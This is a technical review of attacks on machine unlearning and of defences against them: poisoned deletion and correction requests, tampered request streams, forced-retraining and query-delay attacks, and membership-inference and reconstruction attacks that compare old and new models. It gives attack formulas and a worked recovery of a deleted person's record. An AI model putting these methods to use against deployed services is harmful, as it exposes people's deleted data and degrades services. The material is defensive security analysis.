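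The attacker needs a lot of access. They must know the model's parameters or train a substitute model. Attacks built on substitutes with a different architecture still caused errors in 68% to 100% of attempts when any wrong label counted as success. The attacker also needs the right to delete many items. In one CIFAR-10 test, the requests covered 1% to 5% of the training set, or 500 to 2,500 pictures, all from one class, and few accounts on a photo site would own that many.

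The main results omit the updated models' overall accuracy, so it is unclear how well the attack would stay hidden. A single request often caused errors on randomly chosen groups of test items as well as on items similar to the target, which suggests fairly broad damage. Deletions also did more harm when the data contained fewer similar items, so an operator should test rare kinds of photographs separately after a deletion.

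### Images altered before training

A camouflage attacker has to choose a target before the model is trained. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker can choose the target when submitting the deletion request.

The attacker contributes several groups of crafted images, each of which pulls the model's parameters in a different direction. A simplified version has three groups whose pulls v₁, v₂ and v₃ lie in a plane, are equally strong and point 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so together they leave the model where it was. If the attacker later deletes fractions a, b and c of the groups, the parameters move by

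−(a v₁ + b v₂ + c v₃)

Deleting the whole first group moves the model away from v₁. Deleting half of each of the first two groups moves it towards v₃. The attacker can steer the model in any direction in the plane by varying the fractions deleted, and can do so again later if enough images remain.

With n groups, the attacker can move the model's parameters in at most n − 1 independent directions, while a neural network has millions of parameters. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to spread the groups as widely as possible. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the model's parameters at the time of the attack, but doesn't see other people's data. They report that their attack works better than earlier ones on image classifiers.

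An operator who screens these uploads can't search for the target, because the attacker hasn't chosen one yet. Limits on contributions should still help, since one person must control all the groups.

### Corrections and tampered requests

Some services let people correct their data as well as delete it. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who asks the operator to replace genuine training images with slightly altered versions, perhaps claiming that the originals are noisy. The attacker alters the images at the time of the request, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The operator can stop altered deletion requests by using its stored copy of the data, but it can't do that here because a correction has to bring in new data.

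On CIFAR-10, corrections to 6% of the training set (3,000 images) made the model label a chosen bird "dog" in 76% to 87% of attempts with three approximate unlearning methods. These rates come from only five target pictures. Retraining doesn't prevent the attack, since the operator retrains on the altered images. With SISA, an attacker who reached three of five shards and altered the same 6% of the training set succeeded 75% of the time. This is clean-label poisoning that arrives after the operator has screened uploads, so corrected images need the same screening as new ones.

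Zhao and colleagues also describe an attack on a sequence of requests. The attacker owns no training data and tampers with requests that other people send, rather than choosing all the deletions at once as in the single-request attack. The attacker must decide whether to alter each request before seeing the next one, and can't change that decision later. They can make small changes to new or corrected items, or turn a deletion into a correction so that an altered version of the item stays in the training set.

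The attacker wants to bring the model's parameters θ close to those of a harmful target model, θ*, while tampering with few requests. They minimise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² + Σ kₜ

where kₜ is 1 if they alter request t and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much later steps count. A neural network learns when to intervene and what to change. Over 300 requests, it moved small models steadily closer to the target, while random changes did not. These results measure the distance between parameters, which doesn't show how often the models misclassified anything.

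The attacker can tamper with other people's requests only by getting between the users and the operator, for example by breaking into the app that forwards the requests. Digitally signed requests would prevent this if the attacker can't sign for the users. If the operator also sent each user a confirmation of what it did, users could see when the attacker had changed a deletion request into a correction.

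### Dropping items with unusual gradients

Qian and colleagues propose a defence against harmful corrections. Like gradient-matching poison, the altered images can have different gradients from other images in their class.

The operator carries out the corrections, then computes a gradient for every image in each class. It then chooses representative images, called medoids, that minimize the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid. A medoid that is isolated from the other images is suspicious, and the operator unlearns it.

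In the table, SISA was tested on CIFAR-10 and the approximate methods on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish.

| Unlearning method | Share of images corrected | Attack success rate, without → with defence | Test accuracy, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 6% | 75.0 → 5.0 | 62.4 → 73.2 |
| First-order | 6% | 77.5 → 0 | 88.3 → 82.4 |
| First-order | 10% | 100 → 0 | 79.1 → 80.5 |
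| UnrollSGD | 4% | 62.5 → 0 | 88.7 → 83.3 |
| UnrollSGD | 10% | 100 → 0 | 74.9 → 82.6 |

Qian and colleagues write that the defence preserves accuracy and sometimes improves it slightly, which is true for the larger attacks. But when the attacker corrected 4% or 6% of the Dogfish images, the defence lowered accuracy by between five and six points, probably because it removed useful images along with the altered ones. The results don't show how the defence affects accuracy when there is no attack, as is usual for most services.

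Much of that harm is likely to fall on honest people with unusual photographs. If the model is 99% sure of a typical dog picture but only 60% sure of a picture of a rare breed, the loss is forty times as sensitive to the "dog" score for the rare breed, so that picture can look like an outlier. If the training set has many pictures of the breed, they may form a group of their own and avoid being treated as outliers, but a person who uploaded the only two is at much greater risk.

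The defence examines whole classes, so it could also remove photographs of people who made no request. Rare groups would then have even fewer examples, and those left would look more isolated in the next check. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. An operator who uses the method should record which images it flags and have someone review them before removing any.

The method can't undo an attack that consists only of deletions, because the attacker's items are already gone. A service could score the items before deleting them, but an unusual gradient is a poor reason to refuse someone's request.

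### Carrying out a suspicious request

An operator can often carry out a harmful deletion and still avoid some of the harm. If an approximate update lowers accuracy sharply, the operator can discard it and retrain without the requested items. In the usability attack, this should remove almost all the damage. If accuracy on some kind of photograph is still low after retraining, the operator needs new examples of that kind, whether the deletion request came from an attacker or from the photographer with the pictures of beaches at night.

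*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) considers attackers who request the removal of harmless data and offers a bound on its method's approximation error. This bound limits the damage that the method adds, but not the loss that would remain after perfect retraining. The bound also assumes that attackers can't craft data to distort the method's similarity calculation.

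## Keeping deletion affordable and the service available

Full retraining is the safest response to many of the harmful requests described so far, but it also takes the most computation. An attacker who can't damage the model's answers may instead try to make the operator retrain it repeatedly, or send so many deletion requests that ordinary queries have to wait. In their survey, Liu, Xiong and colleagues treat forced retraining as an attack on a model's availability rather than its integrity.

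### Certified removal

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced certified removal, a way to delete data from linear classifiers with a statistical guarantee. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) presents an attack on this method.

The guarantee compares the updated model with a retrained one. Let F be a single item to delete, and let T be any set of models that training might produce. Then the probability P that the updated model falls in T must satisfy

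P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make the models harder to tell apart. Marchant and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, so no outcome could be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one model as with the other, apart from an extra probability of 0.0001.

An approximate update leaves a small error in the weights, which could reveal that the model once learned from the deleted item. The operator hides this error by adding a random term to the loss during training. The operator minimises L(w) + b·w, where L(w) is the original loss and b contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The added term shifts the trained weights slightly in a random direction.

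To delete an item, the operator makes the influence-function update Δw = H⁻¹ ∇L(F). This would give the retrained weights if the loss curved the same way everywhere. It doesn't, so the update misses slightly. The gradient on the retain set would be zero at the retrained weights, and its length after the update measures the miss. The operator keeps an upper bound on this length, β, which starts at zero after training and grows with every deletion:

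β ← β + γ ‖X‖ ‖Δw‖ ‖XΔw‖

- γ limits how quickly the second derivative of the loss can change.
- X is a table with one row of features per retained item, each row scaled to a length of at most 1.
- ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length 1.
- ‖Δw‖ is the length of the update.
- XΔw lists how much the update changes each retained item's score, and ‖XΔw‖ is the length of that list.

Since Δw appears twice, an item that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction adds four times as much to β. The operator retrains from scratch and resets β to zero once it exceeds

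β_trigger = σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

With the settings above and σ = 10, the trigger is about 2.3. Marchant and colleagues cite results by Guo and colleagues in which an update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the operator could make up to 10,000 updates before having to retrain. But the guarantee covers only how similar the models are, not how often the operator has to retrain.

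### Data that make deletion expensive

The attacker in *Hard to Forget* contributes slightly altered items with unchanged labels, waits for the operator to train on them, and then requests their deletion one at a time. To make the items, the attacker repeatedly adjusts their features so that deleting them adds more to β, and undoes any change beyond a set limit. In the main image experiments, the changes could average at most 5% of the brightness range per pixel, although the attacker could concentrate them on a few pixels. Making the items took about nine seconds.

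Suppose the operator retrains when β reaches 1, and an update takes 1 unit of computing while retraining takes 1,000. If each of 10,000 deletions adds 0.0001 to β, the operator retrains once and uses about 11,000 units in total. If each adds 0.01, the operator retrains after every hundred deletions, and the total rises to about 110,000. To cause this increase, the attacker's items only have to move the weights about ten times as far as ordinary ones do. But the attacker needs many deletions, because a hundred of these items among 10,000 ordinary ones would cause only one extra retraining.

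Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), only the 3s and 8s from that set (Binary-MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and sensor readings of human activities (HAR). The middle column comes from tests with 20 to 50 altered items, and the last from tests with 500. Both columns compare ordinary deletions with the attacker's.

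| Data | Deletions before the first retraining | Share of deletions that triggered retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 → 18.5 | 1.3% → 4.4% |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 → 8.2 | 0.7% → 7.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 → 38.9 | 0.8% → 2.2% |
| HAR | 42.2 → 9.0 | 2.4% → 9.4% |

On Binary-MNIST, 500 deletions therefore caused about 38 retrainings instead of three. Testing the first model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, since accuracy was 95.4% with or without 20 altered images, and 500 altered images lowered it by less than a percentage point. But 500 images are about 4% of that dataset, so limits on contributions per account would help here too.

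These results are for a white-box attacker who knows the other training data and the model's weights, but not b. A grey-box attacker who knew only the type of model, and made the items from similar data, did about as well. On MNIST, the operator had to retrain after 19.0 deletions under the grey-box attack and 18.5 under the white-box attack. However, the similar data were test images from the same dataset, and an outsider would rarely have such a close substitute for a private photo collection.

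The operator can make the model less sensitive to individual items by adding more noise or penalising large weights more heavily. With a penalty ten times stronger than in the main Binary-MNIST tests, the operator could carry out 512 of the attacker's deletions before retraining, but accuracy without any attack fell from 95.4% to 92.6%. With less noise and a weaker penalty, the attacker's first deletion triggered retraining.

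Marchant and colleagues also consider rejecting uploads that have an unusually large influence on the model, but this would also reject some uploads from honest users. Unlearning methods with a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down in this way, though they might not fully remove the influence of crafted data. For some simple models, including linear regression, exact methods take the same time regardless of the data, so the attack doesn't work on them.

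In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) have the operator measure the actual gradient on the retain set after each update, instead of relying on a running total of worst-case errors. If the gradient is still too large, the operator makes another update. Under their assumptions, one to three updates per deletion are enough. If they aren't, the operator continues training from the current weights, which happened in 14 of 3,000 deletions in a test on artificial data. The proofs assume randomly drawn data and a fixed order of deletions, so they don't cover items that an attacker designs to need more updates.

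### Answering queries while deletions wait

Certified removal applies to simple models, so the operator of a photo classifier is more likely to use sharded retraining (SISA). The operator must then decide whether to answer queries while retraining a small model.

Hu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *ERASER*, describe an attack on services that pause queries until each deletion is complete. The attacker sends a new deletion request each time the previous one finishes, and the service never gets round to the queries. Even evenly spaced requests cause delays. If retraining a small model takes r seconds and a deletion request arrives every s seconds, with r no greater than s, a query waits on average

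r² / (2s)

seconds. With r = 60 and s = 120, that is 15 seconds. Real delays can be much longer because requests arrive in clusters. On Imagenette, retraining took 513 seconds and deletion requests arrived at the same average interval. The formula gives a wait of about 257 seconds, but queries actually waited 1,388 seconds on average.

Answering queries from the old model avoids these delays, but the data awaiting deletion remains exposed to membership inference, and any poison remains active. Hu, Ni and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring immediate erasure, though the phrase Marchant and colleagues quote, "without undue delay", seems to allow more time.

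ERASER uses the votes of SISA's small models to decide when retraining can wait. For each query, the operator checks whether the models affected by pending deletions could change the winning label if retraining changed their votes in the worst possible way. If they couldn't, the service would give the same answer after the deletion, so it can answer before retraining.

Suppose label a wins with nₐ votes and a rival label b has n_b. Let p be the number of affected models that voted for a, and q the number that voted for neither label. The service can answer immediately if, for every rival,

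2p + q ≤ nₐ − n_b

An affected model that switches from a to b reduces the lead by two votes, and one that switches from a third label to b reduces it by one. Affected models that already voted for b can't reduce it further. If b would win a tie, the operator subtracts 1 from the right-hand side.

For example, suppose 14 of 20 small models label a photograph "dog", four label it "beach" and two label it "wedding". Pending deletions affect three of the "dog" models and one "wedding" model. Against "beach", the left-hand side is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is less than the lead of 10, so the answer is safe. It is also safe against "wedding". If the deletions affected five "dog" models instead of three, the left-hand side for "beach" would be 11 and the query would have to wait.

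This protects the deleted data only if the service returns nothing but the label, because the vote counts could still change. A slow answer could also reveal information by suggesting that pending deletions might alter the result.

Hu, Ni and colleagues tested seven versions of ERASER with 20 shards, 500 deletion requests and 4,500 queries. The table compares four of these versions with an approach that puts deletions first. Purchase is a dataset about online shoppers.

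| When the operator retrains | Average wait, Purchase | Average wait, Imagenette | Small-model retrainings, Purchase / Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with queries paused (no ERASER) | 14.7 s | 1,388 s | 500 / 500 |
| Immediately, in the background | 0.01 s | 14.8 s | 500 / 500 |
| When a query fails the check, with queries paused | 0.57 s | 176 s | 412 / 476 |
| When a query fails the check, in the background | 0.14 s | 45 s | 412 / 476 |
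| When more than 5% of queries have failed, in the background | 3.1 s | 522 s | 350 / 405 |

Background retraining gives the shortest waits but requires separate computers for training and for answering queries. Waiting longer before retraining lets the operator handle several deletions in one run. This reduced retraining by up to 31%, on a dataset of house numbers. The paper also reports a 69% reduction, but its detailed results show that retraining fell *to* 69% of the original number. Two versions not in the table answer a small share of failed queries anyway, which weakens the privacy protection.

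Attackers can target ERASER itself by submitting pictures of random noise. These split the small models' votes, so they often fail the check and trigger retraining. Hu, Ni and colleagues suggest refusing queries on which the model has very low confidence, though this would also affect people who submit blurry photographs.

Colluding contributors can also spread their deletion requests across shards and over time so that the operator can rarely combine them. The operator must then retrain about once per deletion, which cancels the savings shown in the table. A recommended defense is to assign items to shards at random and keep the assignment secret.

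No query can pass the check once more than half the small models are awaiting retraining, and secrecy doesn't prevent this. With 20 shards, deletions in eleven are enough, and an attacker with fifty randomly assigned photographs will usually have some in more than eleven. The operator therefore also needs to control when it accepts deletions for processing.

### Batches, rate limits and fixed schedules

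The table uses the same 10,000 deletions as before, arriving evenly over 100 days. It assumes that one update takes as much computation for a whole batch as for a single item, and that an ordinary batch adds as much to β as its items would separately. The rate limit allows each account one request a day, and the attacker has 20 accounts.

| Policy | Cost with ordinary deletions | Highest cost an attacker can cause | Average wait for an honest user |
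|---|---|---|---|
| Update at once, retrain at the trigger | 11,000 | about 10 million | Almost none |
| The same, with a rate limit | 11,000 | about 2 million | Almost none for a first request |
| Update in daily batches, retrain at the trigger | 1,100 | about 100,000 | Half a day |
| Retrain every ten days, with no updates in between | 10,000 | 10,000 | Five days |

A daily batch of deletion requests can trigger at most one retraining, whatever the attacker puts in it. A fixed schedule completely defeats the slow-down attack because the amount of computation no longer depends on the data, and it works for neural networks too. However, the data to be deleted remain in the model for longer.

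Batching also makes it harder to study one person's deletion by comparing the model before and after an update. The attack in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* requires exactly one deletion between two rounds of probing, and the paper lists batched responses as a possible defence.

Processing all deletion requests in a single batch before release can be unfair, however. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who checks a model before its public release, finds none of his personal information in its answers, and so doesn't ask for deletion. The company then unlearns everyone else's data in one batch and publishes the weights, and the final model reveals Bob's information. If the company instead hosted the model and processed deletions in regular batches, Bob could still ask for deletion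 in the next one.

Rate limits work best when the service also processes deletions in batches. They should count requests rather than photographs, so that someone with fifty photographs can delete them all at once. Rate limits can also protect the model's quality. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers an attacker who sends a burst of deletion requests to a hosted language model so that the repeated updates damage abilities unrelated to the deleted data.

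Operators should compare these policies by total computing time, because approximate unlearning isn't always faster than retraining. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), retraining after each of eight successive requests on CIFAR-10 took 9,854 seconds in total. The paper's main approximate method took longer, mostly because it first had to train extra models to estimate what the unlearned model should look like.

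Training on less data also reduces the computation needed for deletion. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a method for linear classification that selects and stores only some of the examples, so there is less to update when someone asks for a deletion. Its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can see more than the system has stored, such as all the remaining data. An operator that discards the other uploads needs to keep their hashes to check later requests against them.

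An operator using certified removal could also combine daily updates with a fixed retraining schedule. The unlearning algorithm calculates how much a deletion would add to β before applying it, so the operator could postpone any deletion that would exceed the trigger until the next scheduled retraining. This would cap the compute spent on retraining while letting most people's deletions take effect within a day. People with unusual photographs would wait longest, because deleting their data tends to move the weights further, so the operator should choose a retraining interval that is acceptable to them too.

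## Releasing the updated model without exposing data

An updated model can pass every test described so far and still expose the data the operator just removed, because outsiders can compare it with the old model. Suppose a service publishes the average of 100 people's values, which is 50.0. One person leaves, and the new average is 49.5. Either average alone reveals almost nothing about that person's value, but someone who has both can calculate it. The total fell from 100 × 50.0 = 5,000 to 99 × 49.5 = 4,900.5, so the person who left had a value of 99.5.

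The service could help protect her by rounding its averages to one decimal place, so that her value could lie anywhere from about 90 to 109. It could also wait until ten people have left before publishing again, so that the two averages reveal only the total for those ten. But an attacker who controls nine of the ten accounts can subtract their known values and recover the tenth.

A classifier is a much more complicated summary of its training data than an average, but outsiders can compare two versions of it in the same way. The old model is A(D), the new one is A(R) or close to it, and they differ because of the forget set F and chance during training. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this comparison, just as recalculating the average correctly doesn't. The definitions of unlearning and certified removal require the new model to resemble A(R), but they don't limit what someone can infer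 from the new model and A(D) together.

### Finding out whether a photograph was deleted

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who already has an item and wants to know whether the operator trained on it and later deleted it. The fact that an item was used for training can itself be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training set learns that patient's diagnosis.

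The attacker sees the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to each class, but not the parameters. They also need data similar to the training set. As in ordinary membership inference, they train imitation models on this data, but each imitation has two versions, one from before an item is deleted and one from after. The attacker then trains a small classifier on both versions' outputs to distinguish deleted items from items that neither version was trained on, and applies it to the real service's outputs.

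In the main experiments, the operator deleted one item at a time and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing would score 0.5. Adult is a dataset of income records, and Insta-NY is another tabular dataset of personal data.

| Data | Model | Attack on both versions | Attack on the old version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Adult | Small neural network | 0.51 | 0.50 |
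| Insta-NY | Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| MNIST | Small image network | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The decision tree and the logistic regression were safe from ordinary membership inference until the operator deleted data. Deleting one record can change a tree's branches, which changes its answers in an obvious way. The results for neural networks are less clear. The attack barely worked on MNIST, and few companies would release the CIFAR-10 models, which classified at least 94% of their training images correctly but only 48% to 59% of test images.

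The attacker's own data doesn't have to match the training set closely. When Chen and colleagues built the DenseNet attack on CIFAR-10 and used it against a model trained on STL-10, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.81.

However, these scores don't account for how rare deletions are. Suppose an attack flags 90% of deleted photographs and 5% of the others. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 photographs, ten of which the operator has deleted, it will flag nine of those and about 500 others. The attack is more dangerous to someone the attacker already suspects of requesting a deletion.

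### Recovering labels and images

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that don't require access to the deleted images. One reveals the class of the images, and the other reconstructs them.

An ordinary user with query access can carry out the attack on labels. Before the deletion, the user starts with random noise and adjusts it, query by query, until the old model assigns it to a chosen class with more than 99.9% confidence. The user makes ten such probes for each class and submits them again after the update. The class for which the model's confidence drops most is probably the class of the deleted images.

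The researchers tested this on a model they had fine-tuned on 512 pictures from STL-10, about 50 per class. They deleted pictures from one class at a time and counted how many of the ten classes the attack identified correctly.

| Unlearning method | About 5 pictures deleted | Half the class deleted | Whole class deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (approximate) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
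| Retraining | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The five pictures here were a tenth of their class. But the woman's fifty photographs would be a tiny fraction of a class on a site with millions, so this attack probably wouldn't reveal what they showed.

To reconstruct an image, the attacker needs the parameters of both versions. A hosting company has them if the developer uploads each new model to its servers. It doesn't need any training data or knowledge of the unlearning method. If the operator unlearned with one step of gradient ascent, then

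w′ − w = η ∇L(F)

where w and w′ are the old and new parameters. The host can subtract one file from the other and get the gradient of the deleted image, multiplied by the step size. It then looks for a picture x′ that would produce a gradient in the same direction, by minimising

−cos( ∇ℓ(x′), w′ − w ) + α TV(x′)

Gradient-matching poisoners also use the cosine measure. The TV term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over noise, and α sets its weight.

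Hu and colleagues reconstructed recognisable objects from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 after approximate unlearning of a single image. Retraining mostly defeated this attack because its randomness changes the parameters in ways unrelated to the deleted image. A few objects were recognisable after retraining when the training set contained only eight images, a setting the researchers admit may not be practical. Deleting many images together also weakened the attack. The researchers showed five hand-picked recognisable reconstructions after deleting 128 images.

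### Recovering whole records from simple models

Retraining gives much less protection when training involves no chance. In linear regression, each record is a list of features x with an outcome y, and the model predicts x·w. The fitted weights are those that minimise the squared errors, so the same data always give the same weights. Write w for the weights before a deletion and w′ for the weights after retraining. Subtracting the equations that define them gives

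G (w − w′) = (y − x·w) x

where (x, y) is the deleted record and G is a table that adds up the products of every pair of features over the retained records. The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number, the old model's error on that record.

Suppose the model fits a line to three people's data, (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The best line is y = 1 + a, where a is the feature. The third person asks for deletion, and the line becomes y = a. If each record also has a constant feature of 1 for the intercept, then w − w′ = (1, 0) and

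G = [[2, 2], [2, 4]], so G (w − w′) = (2, 2)

The constant feature must be 1, so the attacker divides by 2 and gets (1, 1), which means the deleted person's feature was 1. The divisor, 2, is the old line's error for this person. The old line predicted 2, so the outcome was 2 + 2 = 4, and the attacker now has the whole record.

The attacker doesn't need any individual retained record, but has to know G or estimate it from data about similar people. If G is estimated, the recovered record is only approximate. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a near-perfect attack on deleted records in linear regression, and extends it to other loss functions and model types on tabular and image data. The paper stresses that these models are so simple that people might not otherwise have worried about privacy. Some reconstruction attacks don't need the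 model's weights. *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Gao and others that recovers deleted items and their labels from the outputs of the two versions.

### People who never asked for a deletion

Comparing versions also exposes people whose data stay in the model. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, measure how much the model's confidence in a photograph's correct label changes:

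Δ = p_new − p_old

Both versions have memorised a retained photograph, so each might give its label a probability of 0.99. For a photograph that was in neither version's training set, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 after the update. A change close to zero therefore suggests that the photograph is still in the training set. The attacker uses imitation models to learn the typical range of Δ for retained and unused photographs, then checks which range better fits the target photograph's Δ.

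The attacker in these experiments knows the model's architecture and the training and unlearning procedures, and asks the operator to delete 5% of the training data. Few accounts could request a deletion that large, but the calculation doesn't require the attacker to have made the request, since other people's deletions would change the model too.

The table gives the attack's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of retained and unseen images, so guessing would score 50%. The operator retrained the model from scratch.

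| Data and model | Old version only | New version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| SVHN (house numbers), All-CNN | 69% | 70% | 82% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The attack result for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 looks too good. When Xue and colleagues retrained the model without 5% of its data, its accuracy on new images fell from 81% to 67%. Removing so little data should hardly change accuracy, and Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% with almost no effect. The original and retrained models may have differed in more than the deleted images, which would make the attack easier. The SVHN results are more convincing because accuracy there fell by less than one point.

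Some of the leak may also come from retraining. A second model trained on the same photographs lets the attacker measure memorisation a second time, even if the operator deleted nothing. The experiments didn't include retraining without deletion as a comparison, so they can't show how much of the harm the deletion caused.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that sorts items into deleted, retained and unseen. It uses the probability of the correct label in each version of the model, and the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture or the unlearning method. When the unlearning method was retraining, the attack sorted 59% of items correctly on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), 80% on CIFAR-100 and 92.5% on TinyImageNet, compared with 33% by chance.

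The same researchers tested whether retained data become easier to identify after a deletion. An ordinary attack on a single version recognised 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images in the old model and 91% or 93% in the retrained one (the paper gives both figures). An attack using both versions recognised 96%. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so an attack that called every image "retained" would score 100%. The three-way results do count false alarms, so they are better evidence that comparing versions helps the attacker.

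Fu and colleagues suggest that once the deleted images are gone, training can fit the remaining ones more closely. In their tests, the attack sorted 53% of CIFAR-10 items correctly when both versions were heavily overfitted, but it was weak, at 38%, when neither version did much better on its training images than on new ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that overfitting made little difference to their attack, but their strongest evidence came from decision trees and logistic regression. An operator of an image classifier therefore still has good reason to reduce overfitting.

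### What the defences cost

Many services could return less information. Chen and colleagues report that their attack still worked when the service hid all but the highest probability. Returning only the label stopped it, as did temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident the reported probabilities are. But Fu and colleagues adapted their attack to use labels alone, and it still worked fairly well. A photograph is more likely to have been deleted if the old model classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong.

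The next table shows their results for a small image network with retraining. Each cell gives the percentage of items the attack sorted correctly, followed by the model's accuracy on new images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack / accuracy | CINIC-10: attack / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 68.0 | 77.2 / 55.6 |
| Labels only | 53.3 / 68.0 | 62.5 / 55.6 |
| Dropout | 43.9 / 63.2 | 58.4 / 54.9 |
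| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 / 49.8 | 35.1 / 46.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 / 47.0 | 34.9 / 40.1 |

Returning only labels doesn't reduce accuracy, but customers lose the confidence scores, which they may use to send doubtful photographs to a human reviewer. It also isn't a complete defence, because Liu and colleagues list an attack designed for services that return only labels.

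Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. Fu and colleagues consider it the best compromise. On CINIC-10 it lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point, although the attack still sorted 58% of items correctly. Ending training early works similarly. Xue and colleagues' SVHN results for it are fairly good, although they found it disappointing. Training the All-CNN model for 10 passes over the data instead of 200 lowered its accuracy from about 92% to 88% and the attack's from 82% to 63%.

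Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. During training, the operator caps each example's gradient and adds random noise. The limit is stated with ε and δ, in the same form as the certified removal guarantee, but it compares models trained with and without a person's record. Differential privacy addresses the leak directly, and it reduced the attack's success almost to chance. It also lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by 33 to 43 points in the Dual-View experiments. The larger loss would make most services useless. These datasets were small, and the noise usually reduces accuracy less when there is more training data.

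Repeated releases weaken the differential privacy guarantee for people whose records remain in the training data. If the operator retrains with fresh noise after every deletion, each version uses those records again. Under the simplest rule, which adds the ε values, ten versions with ε = 2 have a combined ε of 20, which is almost no formal protection. Operators who rely on differential privacy should therefore set a limit on the total ε for all releases and count each new version against it.

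Hu and colleagues tested three ways to change an approximately unlearned model before sending it to the host. They conclude that all three make the model much less useful, but their measurements don't support this for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model briefly on 100 additional images, the reconstructions became as blurry as they considered safe, and accuracy rose to 1.17 times that of the undefended model. Adding noise to the unlearning gradient never quite produced that much blur, even when it lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing 90% of the parameters produced enough blur but lowered accuracy by 41%. Fine-tuning takes little enough effort to be worth trying, though the host in these tests didn't try to account for it.

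### Batches and old versions

Processing deletions in batches makes individual records harder to reconstruct. In linear regression, the calculation above then returns a weighted sum of all the deleted records. But an attacker who supplied most of the batch can subtract their own records, just as with the average, so the operator should count the unrelated people in a batch rather than the photographs.

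Batching doesn't reliably prevent membership inference. Chen and colleagues report that their attack also works on groups of deleted items. Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted data from 0.1% to 40% and found that larger deletions made their attack more accurate, probably because the model changed more. A large batch hides the content of each photograph better than it hides that someone deleted it. Batching also doesn't protect against attackers who choose later requests based on earlier answers.

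Operators should stop outsiders from querying old versions of the model. Some commercial platforms keep several versions, and anyone who can still query an old one can compare it with the updated model. Removing access helps against people who become curious after a deletion, but not against someone who has already downloaded the old model's parameters or saved its answers to the photographs they care about. An operator that needs an old copy for its own tests should keep it offline and delete it by a fixed date, since the copy is still influenced by the deleted data.

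An attacker can sometimes tell what was deleted even without the old model. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider deletions that remove an entire class, such as one person's photographs from a face recognition system in which each person is a class. For each class, the attacker tries to construct an input that the new model confidently assigns to that class. This is harder for the deleted class, so a low maximum confidence reveals which class was deleted.

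When the operator had removed one class of ten, the attack correctly judged about 98% of classes as deleted or retained with access to the parameters but no training data, and 78% with query access only. If the score counts all ten classes, as Zheng and colleagues' definition suggests, an attacker who always answered "retained" would score 90%, so the 50% chance level they use seems to be the wrong comparison. The query-only result is therefore weak evidence of a leak, while the result with parameters is strong evidence. Neither result applies to the woman's fifty photographs, because many other people's pictures of dogs and beaches remain in the training data.

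### Why an audit is a different test

An auditor who runs membership inference hopes the attack will fail, because the new model should treat deleted photographs like ones it has never seen. Fu and colleagues point out that auditors usually assume a powerful attacker who may see the parameters. Real attackers tend to have only query access, so experiments that limit the attacker to queries better measure the harm people face.

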